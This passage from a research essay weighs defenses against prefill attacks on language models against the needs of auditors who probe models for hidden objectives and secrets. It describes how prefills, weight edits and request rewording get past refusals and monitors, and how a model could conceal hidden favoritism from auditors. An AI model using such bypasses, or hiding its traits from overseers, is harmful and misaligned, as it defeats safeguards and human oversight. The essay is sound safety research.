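The training worked on Llama 3 8B as Coalson and Hong intended. Even when they removed all ten directions, the model gave harmful replies to only 1% of plain harmful requests. Yet starting its reply with a few supplied words still got past these redundant refusal mechanisms. This fits Kwon's account of prefills as ordinary continuation, because a backup mechanism does little good if nothing triggers it once a reply is under way. All the refusals in the training data started at the first word, and Coalson and Hong suggest that some models may also need training on prefills.

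Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, include such training in a defense with a different main purpose. They want to stop people from editing a downloaded model's weights to remove its refusal direction. An editor finds that direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, so INSEP trains the two groups to overlap along it:

loss = λ_d · separation + λ_r · refusal + λ_c · compliance + λ_p · refusal after an opening

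The λs weight the four terms. The separation term is the squared distance between the two groups' averages, divided by their combined variance. The next two terms preserve the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests. The last is Qi and colleagues' recovery training, except that the software draws a new agreeable opening for every request at every step. A model that sees the same few openings throughout training might learn to recognize them, and varying them should make that harder.

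Across eight models, INSEP had the best average on a composite score. Four of the five attacks behind that score edit the weights, so the score is weak evidence about prefills. Brugere and colleagues also check whether replies are coherent and direct, because a harm classifier labels gibberish safe. Anyone who tests a defense in the user's turn would need the same check, because some models can hardly write a user's message at all and would pass any test that only looked for leaks.

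### The untested user turn

None of these researchers sampled the user's turn. Qi and colleagues placed their openings in the assistant's turn, as did the researchers who ran the prefill tests in the other three papers. *Any-Depth Alignment* also tested adversarial prompts and fine-tuning, Coalson and Hong tested attacks written into the prompt, and Brugere and colleagues tested weight edits. T is therefore unknown for each of these remedies, although measuring it would require little more than changing a marker in the test prompts.

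The remedies would probably carry over to different degrees. Recovery training teaches the model to write a refusal under the assistant's marker. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" makes little sense in a user's message, so the model may not learn to write it there. The checks in *Any-Depth Alignment* could run during a user's message, but inserting the assistant's marker would end the message and start a reply to it. The probe was also trained on harmful conversations, so it probably wouldn't react to "gold".

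Coalson and Hong's method might reach further because it removes the refusal directions at all tokens, including those in the user's turn, but it computes the loss on refusals in the assistant's turn. All four remedies also target harmful content, which leaves open whether they would make a model better at keeping a secret.

### Monitors that read the request

A hosted service can avoid the problem of supplied openings by checking the request before the reply begins. Activations at the end of the request don't depend on later words, so text added to the reply can't change the output of a monitor that reads those activations. The same is true of a separate classifier that reads only the request, and Kwon notes that production systems already use such classifiers.

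Kwon's probe flagged every harmful request in the prefill experiment and none of the harmless ones. This shows only that the probe could separate two familiar sets of requests. On harmful requests from another collection, with different wording, its average score fell from 0.97 to 0.49, just under the threshold of 0.5. It also wrongly flagged 12% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. A probe that Kwon trained on a wider mix of harmful requests caught more harmful requests, but the false alarm rate rose to 64%.

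The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks that rewrite the request. For user-turn sampling, it is unclear what the monitor should check. When the model writes the opening message, there is no request until the model has produced one. When the model writes a follow-up, the earlier question may be as harmless as "What is your secret?" A developer could set the monitor to block that question, but would first have to know that the model is hiding something.

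INSEP might also interfere with Kwon's probe. It makes harmful and harmless requests overlap along one direction at the last token of the prompt, where the probe takes its input. A probe that uses other directions might still distinguish the requests, but a developer would have to test that before relying on both defenses.

### Models that reason first

Prefills are harder to use on reasoning models. If the prefill is placed in the reasoning, the model can still reason toward a different answer. A prefill in the visible answer normally skips the reasoning, but Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reasoned anyway, so it could reconsider the question instead of finishing the supplied sentence. The assistant prefill raised that model's honesty score by 5.9 points, compared with 10.6 for Qwen3-32B, though the two models also differ in size.

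A user prefill did even worse on this model, although it would seem to avoid this problem because the template puts the reasoning in the assistant's turn.

Reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model either. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, prefilling 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including the reasoning model gpt-oss. Reasoning can also expose a secret. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Rager and Bau used prefills to make DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 reveal in its reasoning that it avoids subjects sensitive to Chinese users. Coalson and Hong tested no reasoning models and warn that such models may refuse by different mechanisms.

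### What Anthropic's interface accepts

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling to its customers. Its guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called the technique powerful and suggested it for skipping preambles, enforcing data formats and keeping Claude in character during role-play. The *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) confirm that Anthropic withdrew prefilling from Claude Opus 4.6 and several later models.

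| Date in 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- |
| February 5 | Opus 4.6 launches without support for assistant prefills |
| June 9 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 return an error for prefills, and customers can't switch off their reasoning |
| August 20 | Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Python library drops the older interface for raw text completion |
| October 7 | Haiku 5.5 launches, with a warning that prefills written for Haiku 4.5 can cause an error |
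| November 9 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 return an error if a customer edits an earlier message and then sends back the model's later reasoning |

*FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a post by cormierjohn on the forum of the data company Databricks, quotes the error message from Opus 4.7: "The conversation must end with a user message." This rule blocks assistant prefills. It also prevents user-turn sampling, because the customer has to supply the user's message and the model always writes the reply.

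Raw text access is also being phased out. Anthropic had earlier called its text completion interface a legacy product and warned that future models would not work with it. The August change removed the interface from the Python library, which is a smaller step than shutting down the service itself.

The release notes don't explain why prefills were removed. One plausible reason is to prevent misuse. Another is that words placed at the start of an answer would bypass the reasoning that the newer models always do. As a result of the removal, outside auditors of these models can no longer use a method that three of the four teams in the hidden-objective game relied on. They can't see the raw reasoning either, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 return at most a summary.

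Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 in August and invited researchers to apply for continued access through an external researcher program. That helps people who study older models, but an audit usually concerns the model the public is using now.

### The price of closing every voice

A developer who wants to prevent misuse has good reason to block assistant prefills, since they draw harmful instructions out of many models. There is much less reason to make the simulated user refuse, because users seldom recite dangerous instructions. Plain text is a more serious concern than the simulated user because a document can contain such instructions.

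The harm to auditing is clearer. PRISM-4's simulated users led the auditing agent to the model's favoritism by mentioning where they worked. If the developer had trained the model to leave out that detail, the training would have removed the clue but not the favoritism. The auditor's report would then look the same as one on a model with no hidden behavior.

A developer could try to separate the two aims by training every voice to withhold dangerous instructions without training any voice to keep secrets about the model. Training may not keep these aims separate, though. Joad and colleagues found that adding any one of 11 refusal directions made models refuse more requests of all kinds, so training every voice to refuse dangerous requests might also make the model refuse questions about itself. Researchers could test this with little effort by giving the Taboo model recovery training on harmful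 requests only, then checking whether its secret word also became harder to extract.

Access rules and checks in the surrounding software have an advantage over training because a developer can lift them for an auditor and keep them for everyone else. Training changes the weights for auditors and other users alike. A developer could give auditors a copy of the model from before the training, but that copy might lack the trait they are looking for.

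Developers of open models can't control access after release, so training is their main protection. But an auditor who holds the weights can also examine the model's internal features. Marks and colleagues recorded which features were active at the assistant's marker in 100 ordinary conversations. Of the 83 features that were active more than 90% of the time, two concerned the invented flaws in reward models, though the model had written nothing about them. The researchers only thought of this method after noticing one such feature by chance, and it may work less well for a secret that isn't stated in any training document.

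The drawback of access rules for hosted models is that the developer decides who may check its work. An evaluator working inside a laboratory would need permission to send raw token sequences to the deployed model, sample any turn, and run the model without the extra checks.
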